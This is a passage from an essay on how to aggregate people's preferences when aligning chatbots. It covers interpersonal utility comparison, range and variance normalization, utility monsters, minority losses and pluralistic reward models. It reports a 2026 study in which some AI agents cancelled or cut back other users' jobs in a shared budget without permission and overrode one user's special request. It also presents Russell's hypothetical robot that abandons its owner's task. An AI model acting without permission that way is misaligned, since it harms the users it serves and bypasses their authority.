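In 1970 Sen extended Arrow's framework so that a collective ranking could depend on people's utilities as well as their rankings. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out which rules are possible with different amounts of information. They described each amount by listing the ways utilities can be rescaled without changing the collective ranking. If we can't compare people's units, for example, multiplying Ann's utilities by ten and leaving Bob's alone must not change the ranking.

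The table gives their main results. Every row assumes independence and a strong Pareto condition, under which one option ranks above another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The rows for the sum and for leximin also assume that the ranking doesn't depend on which person is which. Leximin is maximin with ties broken by comparing the next worst-off person.

| What we can compare between people | Rescalings that must not matter | Rule that remains |
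|---|---|---|
| Nothing; we have only rankings | Any order-preserving change, different for each person | Dictatorship |
| Nothing, but we can measure each person's own gains | aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ, with a separate zero and unit for each person | Dictatorship |
| Gains, but not levels | aᵢ + buᵢ, with separate zeros and one shared unit | The sum, and so the average |
| Levels, but not gains | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Leximin, given two further conditions |
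| Gains and levels | a + buᵢ, with a shared zero and unit | The sum, leximin and possibly others |

The second row matters most for Harsanyi's approach. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure how large one of Ann's gains is relative to another of her gains, which is much more information than a ranking gives. But when a rule must rank two options using only people's utilities for those two, it has just two numbers for each person. We can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order by changing the zero and unit, so only the order is left and Arrow's theorem applies again. A shared zero doesn't help if its position is arbitrary and the units are still separate. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities, avoids this result only by requiring a fixed zero and utilities above it.

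If people's utilities share a unit, a short argument leads to ranking outcomes by the sum of utilities. Suppose one outcome gives Ann 5 and Bob 1, and another gives Ann 2 and Bob 4, so both add up to 6. It doesn't matter who gets which utility, so we can treat the first outcome as giving Ann 1 and Bob 5. It also doesn't matter where each person's zero is set, so we can subtract 1 from Ann's utility in both outcomes and 4 from Bob's. The first outcome now gives Ann 0 and Bob 1, and the second gives Ann 1 and Bob 0. These differ only in who gets what, so the two outcomes are equally good. The same steps work for any two outcomes with equal sums, and the Pareto condition makes a larger sum better.

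The chatbot example shows why comparing people's levels of utility is different from comparing their gains. Maximin picks C, because nobody gets less than 0.65. Adding 1 to every minority user's utilities leaves all gains unchanged, but it makes the majority users the worst off under each policy, so maximin picks A. The average picks A both times. A developer who can compare gains but not levels can therefore use the average but has no basis for using maximin. A developer who can compare only levels can't rely on the average, because replacing everyone's utilities with their cube roots preserves every comparison of levels but changes the policy with the highest average from A to B.

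d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that anyone who accepts comparisons at all would accept only one kind. They consider the last row the natural one, and it doesn't select a single rule. Even full comparability, then, leaves the developer to choose between the average and its rivals on ethical grounds.

### Giving everyone the same range

One well-known proposal for fixing the units sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1:

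ûᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(worst)) / (uᵢ(best) − uᵢ(worst))

Ranking options by the sum of these numbers is called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Their main change is to the independence condition, which they weaken so that the collective ranking can respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. They quote Arrow's point that if the only evidence that someone strongly prefers x to y comes from their preferences, that evidence must come from how they compare x and y with other options, which his original independence condition excludes.

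Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by adding one principle to Harsanyi's. They measure how strongly a person prefers one lottery to another by the equivalent change in the probability of getting their favourite outcome instead of their least favourite. Under the added principle, society should be indifferent between two lotteries if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum of people's utilities. When one person's gain equals the other's loss, that sum is the same for both lotteries only if the two people have equal weights.

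This supplies the equal weights that Harsanyi's theorem lacks, but only by building an assumption of equality into the measure of strength. Karni and Weymark say that they treat people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". They follow Robbins, who wrote that this postulate must rest "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". They give three defences of their measure, including its simplicity, and call all three contentious.

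In the chatbot example, the majority's utilities range from 0.65 to 0.9 and the minority's from 0.1 to 0.65. If both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the majority's utilities become 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C, and the minority's become 0, 0.91 and 1. The averages are then 0.90 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.10 for C. A wins by a much wider margin than before because rescaling gives both groups' stakes equal weight, although the minority had more than twice as much at stake.

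Adding a policy that nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose policy D insults majority users, giving each of them a utility of −0.2 and each minority user 0.1. The minority's range stays the same, but the majority's grows from 0.25 to 1.1, which shrinks the majority's preference for A over B once utilities are rescaled. A still scores 0.90, while B rises to 0.91 and wins. Any method that works only from each person's own preferences is in the second row of the table, so it must violate independence if it satisfies the Pareto condition and isn't a dictatorship. A language model makes the problem worse because its options include every possible text. The bottom of each person's scale is then the worst reply they could receive, which nobody has identified.

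The rule also inflates the preferences of people who care little. Suppose 60 of 100 users slightly prefer a reply formatted as a table, with a utility of 0.51 for the table and 0.50 for plain sentences. The other 40 use screen readers that handle tables badly, so their utility is 0.2 for the table and 0.9 for plain sentences. Plain sentences have the higher average utility, 0.66 to 0.386. But if we rescale each person's utilities for this choice so that the worse option gets 0 and the better one gets 1, the table wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

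### Equal say and equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose equalising the variance instead of the range:

ûᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − mean of uᵢ) / (standard deviation of uᵢ)

Here the mean and standard deviation are calculated across the options, and each person's utilities end up with a standard deviation of 1. Their paper is mostly about a person who has to weigh moral theories against each other while unsure which is true, but they think its arguments are also relevant to comparisons between people.

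Proponents of equalising variance want to give everyone an "equal say", and they object that equal ranges fail to do this. One user might sort replies into acceptable and unacceptable and see little difference within each group, while another loves one reply, hates another, and has only mild preferences among the rest. With equal ranges, the first user's preference between two ordinary replies can count for almost the full range, while the second user's preference between the same two counts for almost nothing. Equalising the variance shrinks the first user's scale relative to the second's.

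Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give a geometric argument. A person who is indifferent between all options has no influence, so we can measure someone's influence by the distance from their list of utilities to the nearest list in which all the numbers are the same. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so it supports equal variances. But if we measure distance by the largest single deviation, the same argument supports equal ranges, and if we add up absolute deviations, it supports a third method. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct. A second argument, based on voting power, also supports equal variances if we count how much a person gains from getting their way, but it supports yet another method if we count only how often they do. They prefer variance because it is the only method that both arguments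 support. Their collaborator on this work is less satisfied, writing in the online post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense".

Unlike the range, the variance depends on how we count the options. With policies A, B and C, equalizing variances still selects A. Suppose we add 200 slight rewordings of B and 200 of C, each worth exactly as much to every user as the original. Almost all the options are now worth 0.6 or 0.65 to the minority, so the standard deviation of their utilities shrinks to about 0.04, A becomes an enormous loss for them on the new scale, and B wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would weight the options by how likely we thought we were to face them before learning anything about the world. For a chatbot, a developer could instead weight replies by how often the reference model produces them, but then the comparison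 between people would depend on what the model in training tends to write.

With both methods, we must also decide whether to set the scale separately for each choice or once for all choices. If we set it separately and a choice has only two options, both methods give everyone who isn't indifferent the same gap between the options' scores, so adding up the scores amounts to majority voting. The circle among the three grief replies then comes back. A single scale across all prompts avoids this and lets a user's preferences count for little on layout and a lot on religion. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a single scale but concede that it is much harder to apply.

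Even a single scale can't represent someone who cares less than other people about everything. An easygoing user with slight preferences gets the same variance as a user who cares a great deal about the answers. One slight preference is enough to give a person full weight. Only someone who is exactly indifferent between all options has no influence, because their standard deviation is zero and the formula can't rescale it.

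Whether this is a flaw depends on what the scale is for. If it is meant to describe how much people gain and lose, it misrepresents the easygoing user's stakes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish this purpose from treating people fairly when their stakes differ, and from reaching an agreement when there is no fact about whose stakes are larger. Giving everyone an equal say may suit those two purposes. But the result is then a kind of vote in which people can express how strong their preferences are, and the developer should not present it as the policy that benefits people most on average.

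### The utility monster

If we leave everyone's utility scale as it is, a few people with very strong preferences can outweigh everyone else. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose, so a utilitarian would have to give it everyone's resources.

In the chatbot example, one such user is enough to change the result. If a single minority user's utilities are 300 times larger than in the original table, policy C has the highest average, even though 90 of the 100 users like it least. A multiplier of just over 9 is enough to change the choice from A to B.

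Nozick assumed that the monster really does gain this much, so better measurement wouldn't answer him. A utilitarian can reply that we have trouble imagining such a creature, or that its gains would matter that much if it existed. Neither reply helps a developer who sees a very large number and can't tell whether it reflects an intense need or an arbitrary unit. Scaling everyone's utilities to the same range or variance removes the monster's outsized influence by shrinking its utilities, but it also shrinks those of a person in real distress who has more at stake than everyone else.

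Gölz and colleagues take a middle course by assuming that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. This limits how much anyone can have at stake, but a user who cares little can still have utilities of 0.50 and 0.52 for two options. As they point out, the assumption is weaker than requiring everyone to have the same range. It still presupposes a common unit, because a gap of 0.5 has to mean the same for every user before we can average their utilities.

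### One β for everyone

In the Bradley–Terry model, that common unit comes from the choice precision β. If each person i has their own precision βᵢ, the probability that they pick response y over response z depends only on βᵢ multiplied by the utility gap. Someone with βᵢ = 5 and a gap of 0.2 picks the better response 73% of the time, and so does someone with βᵢ = 1 and a gap of 1. We couldn't tell from their choices between responses which of them has more at stake, however many choices we observed. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same β, which assumes that two people who choose equally consistently have equally strong preferences.

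Suppose Ann picks y over z 95% of the time, and Bob picks z over y 73% of the time. If both have precision β = 5, Ann's utility gap is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.2, so y has the higher average. But Bob may be tired or reading in his second language, and his precision may really be 1. In that case, the same choices imply that his gap is 1, and z has the higher average.

One reason precision might vary is that some people decide more hastily than others. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two responses and chooses when the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold b. If the difference in utility is v, the person picks the better response with probability σ(2bv), so β is twice the threshold. Someone who decides hastily has a low threshold, and a model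 with one β for everyone will underestimate the strength of their preferences. The paper uses response times to measure how strong people's preferences are, and presents this as the way to obtain the comparability that d'Aspremont and Gevers showed to be necessary. But its main results assume that everyone has the same threshold, which, as Echenique and colleagues note, amounts to assuming one β. The paper covers unequal thresholds in an appendix.

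The mistake can change which policy a developer picks. Suppose the utilities in the 90/10 example came from fitting a model with one β, but the minority users were half as precise as the majority. Their true utility gaps would be twice as large as the fitted ones, as in the doubling at the start of this section, and the best policy would be B. Annotators who work quickly or know little about a topic would lose influence in the same way.

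Very consistent people gain influence. With β = 5, someone who picks a response 99.9% of the time has a utility gap of about 1.4, seven times that of someone who picks it 73% of the time. Someone who always picks the same response has an infinite gap, so a firm habit is enough to make a person a utility monster. Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 prevents this, but the model then can't fit choices that are more than 99.3% consistent.

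Even if everyone did have the same β, their choices would reveal only differences in utility between options. The data would then let us compare people's gains but not their utility levels, which is enough to maximize average utility but not to apply maximin.

### Rough comparisons

Sen argued that comparisons between people don't have to be exact. Nero may have enjoyed watching Rome burn, but we can be confident that his pleasure was smaller than the Romans' losses without knowing exactly how much smaller. Harsanyi also thought that people can make some comparisons because they have similar psychologies and backgrounds.

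A developer could likewise choose a range of plausible multipliers and rule out any policy that does worse than another throughout that range. If she thinks the minority's utilities in the 90/10 example should be multiplied by between 0.5 and 1.5, A is best whatever the exact number. If she thinks the range is 1 to 3, she can rule out C but can't choose between A and B.

How precisely utilities must be compared depends on the size of the groups as well as on their stakes. In the earlier example, 60 users prefer a secular reply to a message about grief and 40 prefer a faith-affirming one, and all the preferences are equally strong. Multiplying the minority's utilities by more than 1.5 reverses the choice. With 51 users against 49, a multiplier of 1.05 is enough, and no known method can compare people's utilities that finely.

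## What happens to people who are outnumbered?

Suppose a developer already runs policy B from the 90/10 example and considers switching to policy A. Each of the 90 majority users would gain 0.1, and each of the 10 minority users would lose 0.5. The gains total 9 and the losses total 5, so average utility would rise by 0.04, and a developer who maximises the average would switch.

The average doesn't depend on who gains and who loses. If k people gain g each and m people lose l each, the average rises whenever kg is greater than ml. The change counts as an improvement once enough people gain, however large l is and however small g is. Limiting everyone's utility to between 0 and 1, as Gölz and colleagues do, doesn't remove the problem. One user could fall from 1 to 0, the largest loss the scale allows, and the average would still rise if a million other users, far fewer than the largest chatbots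 have, each gained slightly more than a millionth.

### The separateness of persons

Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons by treating a society like a single person, and Harsanyi's observer argument left this objection unanswered. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) gives the example of a visit to the dentist, which makes sense to put up with because the same person benefits later. The ten minority users under policy A get no such benefit.

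Nozick made a similar complaint. He wrote that a person sacrificed for others gets no "overbalancing good" in return, and "his is the only life he has". But he and Rawls built very different political theories on this idea. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the difference to their views of what matters morally about being a person. They would probably disagree about policy A as well. Rawls cared about how institutions distribute benefits. If a chatbot became important enough to count as one of those institutions, he would ask whether the minority could accept A's terms. Nozick cared about what people may do to each other without consent. A company that declines to adapt its chatbot to ten customers hasn't taken anything from them, so he might not object to A. He would object if the majority's extra 0.1 came from something done to the ten, such as a model using the ten's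 private conversations to entertain other users.

Utilitarians reply that almost any choice leaves someone worse off without compensation. Each majority user loses 0.1 if B is chosen over A, or 0.25 if C is, and they get nothing in return either. Chappell and Meissner quote Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who point out that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts such losses. Rawls's own theory would also require them of the wealthy. So the lack of compensation can't be what is wrong with policy A. The minority needs a further objection, such as that each of them loses five times as much as anyone else gains, or that the loss falls on people who end up badly off.

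The philosopher R. M. Hare denied that utilitarians overlook the difference between people. In his view, equal concern for everyone just means giving everyone's interests equal weight. Chappell adds that a utilitarian can value each person's well-being separately. If there is only enough antivenom for one of two poisoned people, a good utilitarian feels torn, unlike someone choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. This seems a good answer to the charge that utilitarians regard people as interchangeable. But it doesn't change the developer's decision, since she would regret the loss to the ten minority users and still pick A.

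### The transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon's version of the objection depends on how much each individual stands to lose. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines that equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and Jones is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, while many people are watching a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait, but the shocks will continue. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, half-jokingly doubted that most people would interrupt the match. Philosophers who discuss the case usually think we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

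Scanlon's explanation is that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allows it, and that only individuals have grounds for rejecting principles. The viewers therefore can't add their complaints together, and we should compare Jones's pain with what a single viewer would miss.

We can apply this to the chatbot by asking how much more each user would have had under the policy that suits them best:

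| Policy | Complaint of each majority user | Complaint of each minority user |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 |

The strongest individual complaint is 0.55 under A, 0.10 under B and 0.25 under C. A developer who wants to minimize the strongest complaint picks B. A developer who uses maximin, which depends only on how well off people end up, picks C.

Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, stresses that whether someone has sufficient reason to reject a principle depends on the reasons other people have for wanting it. So a majority user can't reject policy B just because A suits him better. Scanlon contrasts this with the view of Gerald Gaus, who requires each person to have reason, by their own standards, to prefer a principle to having none, which lets one person who cares nothing for others block a duty to help them. Scanlon now thinks that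 his own original formulation has "some serious problems". One difficulty he discusses is that weighing one person's complaint against another's seems to require more help for people in need than most of us think we owe.

Group sizes don't appear in the table, so B wins whether the split is 90 to 10 or a million to one. That seems right for electric shocks, but less clearly so for a chatbot's style. Some philosophers therefore allow small complaints to add up against a larger one, but only if the small ones are not trivial in comparison. It is hard to decide whether 0.1 is trivial next to 0.5. It also matters how serious the 0.5 is, and the utilities don't show whether a minority user's loss is more like an hour of electric shocks or an irritating tone of voice.

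Derek Parfit thought that we should rescue Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers, not because complaints can't be added together. We can test this by keeping the gains and losses in the chatbot example but changing where people start. Suppose ten users are at 0.95 and would fall to 0.45, while ninety users are at 0.1 and would rise to 0.2. The ten still have the strongest complaint, so comparing complaints one at a time protects them, even though they would still be far better off than the ninety after the change. Parfit preferred to add up gains and losses, giving more weight to those of people who are badly off.

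Chappell and Meissner also suggest that our intuitions about the transmitter room are unreliable, because we react in much the same way to a million viewers as to a billion. This may be true, but it doesn't explain away doubts about policy A, since ninety people are easy to imagine.

### Strong preferences and taking turns

Maximising the average protects minorities better than majority voting when they have more at stake. If 90 users prefer A and 10 prefer B, A wins a vote no matter how much the ten would lose. A developer who maximises the average picks B if each of the ten would lose more from A than nine times what each of the 90 would gain. In the earlier example of table formatting, 40 screen-reader users prevailed over 60 people who slightly preferred tables.

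This protection weakens as the group gets smaller. To lower the average, a group that makes up 1% of users must lose more than 99 times as much per person as everyone else gains. Suppose only 1% of users rely on screen readers and each loses 0.7 when the chatbot answers in tables, while everyone else gains 0.02. Tables now raise the average, because 0.99 × 0.02 is about 0.020 and 0.01 × 0.7 is only 0.007. If utilities must lie between 0 and 1, any change that gives everyone else more than about 0.01 raises the average, however much the 1% lose.

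Another reply is that people who lose on one question will win on others. Parfit used a similar idea to defend adding up small benefits. Imagine a community of a little over a million people who must choose between giving one person an extra year of life and giving everyone else an extra minute. If they face this choice once for each member, everyone gains a year if they always choose the year, and about two years if they always choose the minute.

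The same reasoning supports policy A if users take turns being in the minority. Suppose there are ten kinds of question, with a different ten users in the minority on each. If everyone asks one question of each kind, A gives each user a total of 9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 8.2, and B gives each user 9 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 7.8. Everyone does better under A, so nobody has a complaint about choosing it over B.

Now suppose the same ten users are in the minority on every question. Each of them gets a total of 1 under A and 6 under B. The average utility of each policy hasn't changed, so a developer who looks only at the average can't tell the two situations apart.

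Between these extremes, a user gains 0.1 from A each time she is in the majority and loses 0.5 each time she isn't, so she does better under A if she is in the minority on fewer than one question in six. If every user had an independent 10% chance of being in the minority on each of 100 questions, only about 2% of users would do worse under A. With 1,000 questions, almost nobody would. But asking more questions doesn't help people whose preferences are correlated across questions. Someone who belongs to a small religion may be in the minority on grief, marriage, schooling and end-of-life care, all because of her religion.

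For many people the correlation is probably modest. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that demographic and ideological traits explain only part of the variation in people's preferences, and that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. So the reply may work for most users, but it fails for those who are repeatedly in the minority, who are the people the objection is about.

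Chappell and Meissner extend Parfit's argument to single choices. They argue that the value of giving everyone an extra minute doesn't depend on what else the community decides, so if it is the better choice when repeated a million times, it is also the better choice once. Someone who shares Rawls's concern can reject the premise, because whether it is acceptable for ten users to lose out on the next question may well depend on whether they lost out on the previous nine.

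### A model for each group

The screen-reader users and everyone else don't really need to compete. The chatbot could give plain sentences to users with screen readers and tables to everyone else. If person i's utility depends only on the reply yᵢ that she gets herself, the average is

(1/n)[u₁(y₁) + u₂(y₂) + … + uₙ(yₙ)],

and a developer can maximise it by choosing the best reply for each person separately. Nobody has to lose for someone else to gain. The developer doesn't even need to compare one person's utility with another's.

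In practice, most users provide too little data to train a model of their own. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes how developers get around this by assuming that people's preferences vary along a few shared dimensions, estimating where a user lies on them from a handful of her choices, and adjusting a shared model accordingly. This should work best for users who resemble many others, because their choices largely determine the shared dimensions. People with unusual preferences may get a poor fit, so those who most need personalisation would benefit least from it.

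Developers can also sort annotators into groups and train a reward model for each, but a group may have too few members to provide enough data, and its members may disagree. In a 2025 paper, Halpern and colleagues instead fit several reward functions r₁, …, rₖ, with weights α₁, …, αₖ that add up to one, without using groups or individual profiles. For every pair of responses y and z, the total weight of the functions that score y above z should match the share of annotators who prefer y to z. They call this pairwise calibration. In the 90/10 example, a function with the majority's ranking and weight 0.9, and another with the minority's ranking and weight 0.1, would match perfectly. The developer then trains a separate policy on each function.

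Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. But Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close. The number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. In practice, they add one function at a time, each trained on the disagreement that the earlier ones missed. They tested this on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with simulated ones. On new prompts, two to four functions matched the split among annotators better than any single function that has to favour one response in each pair. The improvement tapered off at about six functions.

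How much this helps a minority depends on how the developer uses the policies. Suppose the minority's own policy is the mirror image of policy A, giving minority users 0.9 and majority users 0.1. If each user can choose a policy, everyone gets 0.9. If the system instead picks a policy at random for each request, according to the weights, a minority user gets 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, only slightly more than the 0.1 they get under A, and the average falls to 0.756. Halpern and colleagues suggest random selection mainly for creative work, where variety is useful in itself. The system could also show users several answers side by side or combine them into one.

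Pairwise calibration also can't show whether the same people are always in the minority. If 10% of annotators dissent on each of ten kinds of question, the data look the same whether it is the same 10% each time or a different 10%. The two functions described above would fit these data perfectly, but so would ten functions with a weight of 0.1 each, each differing from the majority on a different kind of question. A user who is always in the minority could then choose among ten policies, each of which suits her on only one kind of question. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recover the true distribution of preferences without knowing which annotator made which choice. Recording that information would help, though they doubt that people's preferences are stable enough across contexts to sort them into fixed groups.

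Halpern and colleagues worry that some of the functions could represent extreme views, and they prove that a developer can drop these outliers without losing much calibration. They count a function as an outlier if it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator much more often than the best possible function does. Where the two groups in the 90/10 example differ, the majority's function disagrees with 10% of annotators and the minority's with 90%. The minority's function is therefore an outlier unless the developer tolerates nine times the lowest possible disagreement. Removing it adds at most 0.01 to the average squared error because the group is small. The measure doesn't distinguish extreme views from uncommon ones, so a developer who used it to filter out extremists could remove an ordinary minority too.

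Both papers warn that a model tailored to a single user, even if it suits her well, may reinforce what she already believes. Halpern and colleagues limit the number of functions partly for this reason. They also think that on highly contested issues a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often better than one that reflects the user's side.

### When users share a resource

Separate models solve less of the problem when one person's utility depends on what other people's models do. A student whose chatbot refuses to write her essay may get a lower grade if her classmates' chatbots write theirs. Her utility is then a function of everyone's replies, uᵢ(y₁, …, yₙ), and the developer can no longer maximise average utility by giving each person the reply they want.

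*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this problem with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks for a user. It tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 simulated scenarios where several users wanted different things from a shared resource. In some runs, a single agent, the coordinator, acted for everyone. In others, each user had their own agent, and the agents either could or could not message each other. The table compares the coordinator with teams of agents that could message each other, all using Claude Opus 5.

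| What users share | Measure of success | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI jobs overnight | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Time to test and merge code before a release | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

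The clinic figures are for scenarios in which information about a patient arrived over several calls. The gap in those scenarios was widest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, at 93% to 57%. When patients gave all the information in one call, the gap shrank to four percentage points or less for three of the five models. Communication mattered most for the shared budget, where Opus 5 teams that couldn't send messages achieved 7% of the best possible value.

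A fourth set of scenarios is closer to the situation of someone who is outnumbered. Groups of 4 to 16 users ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator, which all the users shared, honoured the request about twice as often as teams in which that user had an agent of her own. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request.

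This was often a failure of coordination more than a conflict of interest. Another agent had nearly always passed the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they simply ran them again. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all the scenarios from about 70% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Separate agents can therefore do well, but each setting needed a different fix, and people who share a resource may have nobody in charge who can impose one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly describes agents as working well together when they can treat each other as tools, but struggling with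 peers that have their own goals.

The shared budget couldn't cover every job, so users' interests conflicted. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Runs where this happened usually achieved more total value than other runs of the same scenario. An agent could raise the total by sacrificing another user's work, just as a developer can raise the average by switching from B to A.

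A coordinator doesn't remove this conflict, since it also has to decide which jobs to drop. In these scenarios, it scores highest by completing the most valuable set of jobs, even if one researcher ends up with nothing.

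## Whose preferences count, and do all of them?

So far, the population in the 90/10 example has been the chatbot's 100 users, and all of their preferences have counted. Before a developer can average utilities, she has to decide which people to include and which of their preferences to count. Either decision can change which policy has the highest average utility.

### Annotators, users and everyone else

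Halpern and colleagues define average welfare over a "target population of annotators". They treat inferring users' preferences from sampled annotators as a generalisation problem, like predicting preferences about prompts that nobody has judged. Statistical methods can handle this if the annotators resemble the users. But a chatbot also affects people who never use it, and a sample of users' preferences about the replies they receive leaves out what those other people prefer.

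Suppose the 90/10 split describes the annotators, while the users split 70/30. Suppose also that people mostly use the chatbot to draft messages, and that the majority prefers a blunt style that recipients dislike. Each of 100 users writes to a different person, whose utility is 0.3 under policy A, 0.5 under B and 0.8 under C.

| Population | Average under A | Average under B | Average under C |
|---|---|---|---|
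| 100 annotators, split 90 to 10 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 100 users, split 70 to 30 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| The same users and their 100 recipients | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.725 |

A is best for the annotators, B for the users, and C once the recipients count as well. A developer could get the middle row right by recruiting annotators who match her users. For the last row, she would have to ask recipients what they think of the messages.

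*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that raters' preferences may diverge from what is good for society. It treats alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. An assistant can go wrong by favouring the user at society's expense, as policy A does here, or by favouring the developer. An average over everyone affected gives the developer's interests almost no weight, because its staff and shareholders are a tiny share of the people its model affects. But the developer still decides whom to include in the average. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that the developer chose every feature of the system a user relates to and may revise it later, so studying only the AI's behaviour misses these decisions.

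An AI that gives everyone's preferences equal weight may neglect its owner. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who defends a preference-based approach to AI in *Human Compatible* (2019), imagines a household robot that abandons its owner's dinner because people in another country need help more urgently. If everyone's preferences count equally, the robot is right to do this, but few people would buy one. A utilitarian can reply that average utility may be higher if each assistant mainly serves its owner and avoids harming others, because an assistant can't help anyone if nobody buys it.

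### People who don't exist yet

Future people can't be annotators, though we can guess that they will want clean water and a stable climate. Decisions that affect how many people there will be are harder. Average and total utility rank policies identically if the population is the same size under each policy, but may rank them differently if it isn't.

If the ten minority users out of 100 stop using the chatbot because of policy A, the average utility of its users rises from 0.82 to 0.9, while their total utility falls from 82 to 81. A developer who averages over current users can therefore improve her score by driving unhappy people away. She can avoid this by continuing to count the people who left, but she can't do the same for people who are never born.

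Suppose 100 people have lives worth 0.9 each, on a scale where zero means a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. A policy would lead to the birth of 50 more people, with lives worth 0.6 each, and affect nobody else. Total utility would rise from 90 to 120, but the average would fall from 0.9 to 0.8. The standard objection to average utilitarianism is that it counts such a policy as a loss, even though the new people have good lives and nobody is worse off. The theory also implies that creating one person with a miserable life, worth −0.5, would be better than creating those 50, because the average would then fall only to about 0.886.

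Maximising total utility leads to what Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Ten thousand people with lives worth only 0.01 each have a total of 100, so the theory ranks them above 100 people with lives worth 0.9 each, whose total is 90.

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem doesn't resolve this, because it assumes a fixed list of people. His imaginary observer doesn't resolve it either, because her choice depends on whether she is certain to exist. If she is, and has an equal chance of being anyone alive, she maximises the average, which is the view Harsanyi took. If she instead has an equal chance of being any of the 150 possible people, and not existing counts as zero, the smaller population is worth 0.6 to her and the larger one 0.8, so she agrees with the total view.

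Most chatbot replies don't affect how many people are born, so the choice between average and total utility would matter more for a system that planned housing or health policy over several decades. Such a system would also need more information than comparisons of replies provide. Maximizing total utility requires a meaningful zero, because adding 1 to everyone's utility can change which population has the highest total. Adding 1 never changes which has the highest average, but maximizing the average still requires comparing how well off different people are, because the people in one outcome may not exist in the other. The Bradley–Terry model provides neither a zero nor these comparisons, since it recovers only the differences between one person's utilities.

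### Hostile preferences

As the previous section explained, a chatbot that knows its users' tastes can often give everyone what they want. Suppose 90 users want secular replies to messages about grief and 10 want faith-affirming ones. Each gets a utility of 0.9 from the reply they want and 0.3 from the other, so personalised replies average 0.9. Now suppose each of the 90 also dislikes the chatbot affirming anyone's faith, and loses 0.08 if it does. Personalised replies now average 0.828, while secular replies for everyone average 0.84. A developer who maximises the average would deny the ten users the reply they want just because other people disapprove of it.

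In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi argued that utilitarians should ignore preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He saw utilitarianism as an expression of goodwill towards other people, and thought goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. Such preferences do exist. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games, such as "Joy of Destruction", in which some people make others worse off even at a cost to themselves.

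The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude more preferences. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, about what someone gets for herself, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If their support counts, the swimmers' interests count more than once. Affection has the same effect. If a mother's utility includes half of her son's well-being, and we add his own utility to hers, his well-being counts one and a half times, while that of someone with no friends or family counts only once.

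Harsanyi eventually took a similar view. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he says that social utility should exclude all external preferences, even if they remain part of an individual's own utility.

Russell's proposal is closer to Harsanyi's original one. In *Human Compatible*, he writes a person's utility roughly as

u_Ann = w_Ann + c·w_Bob,

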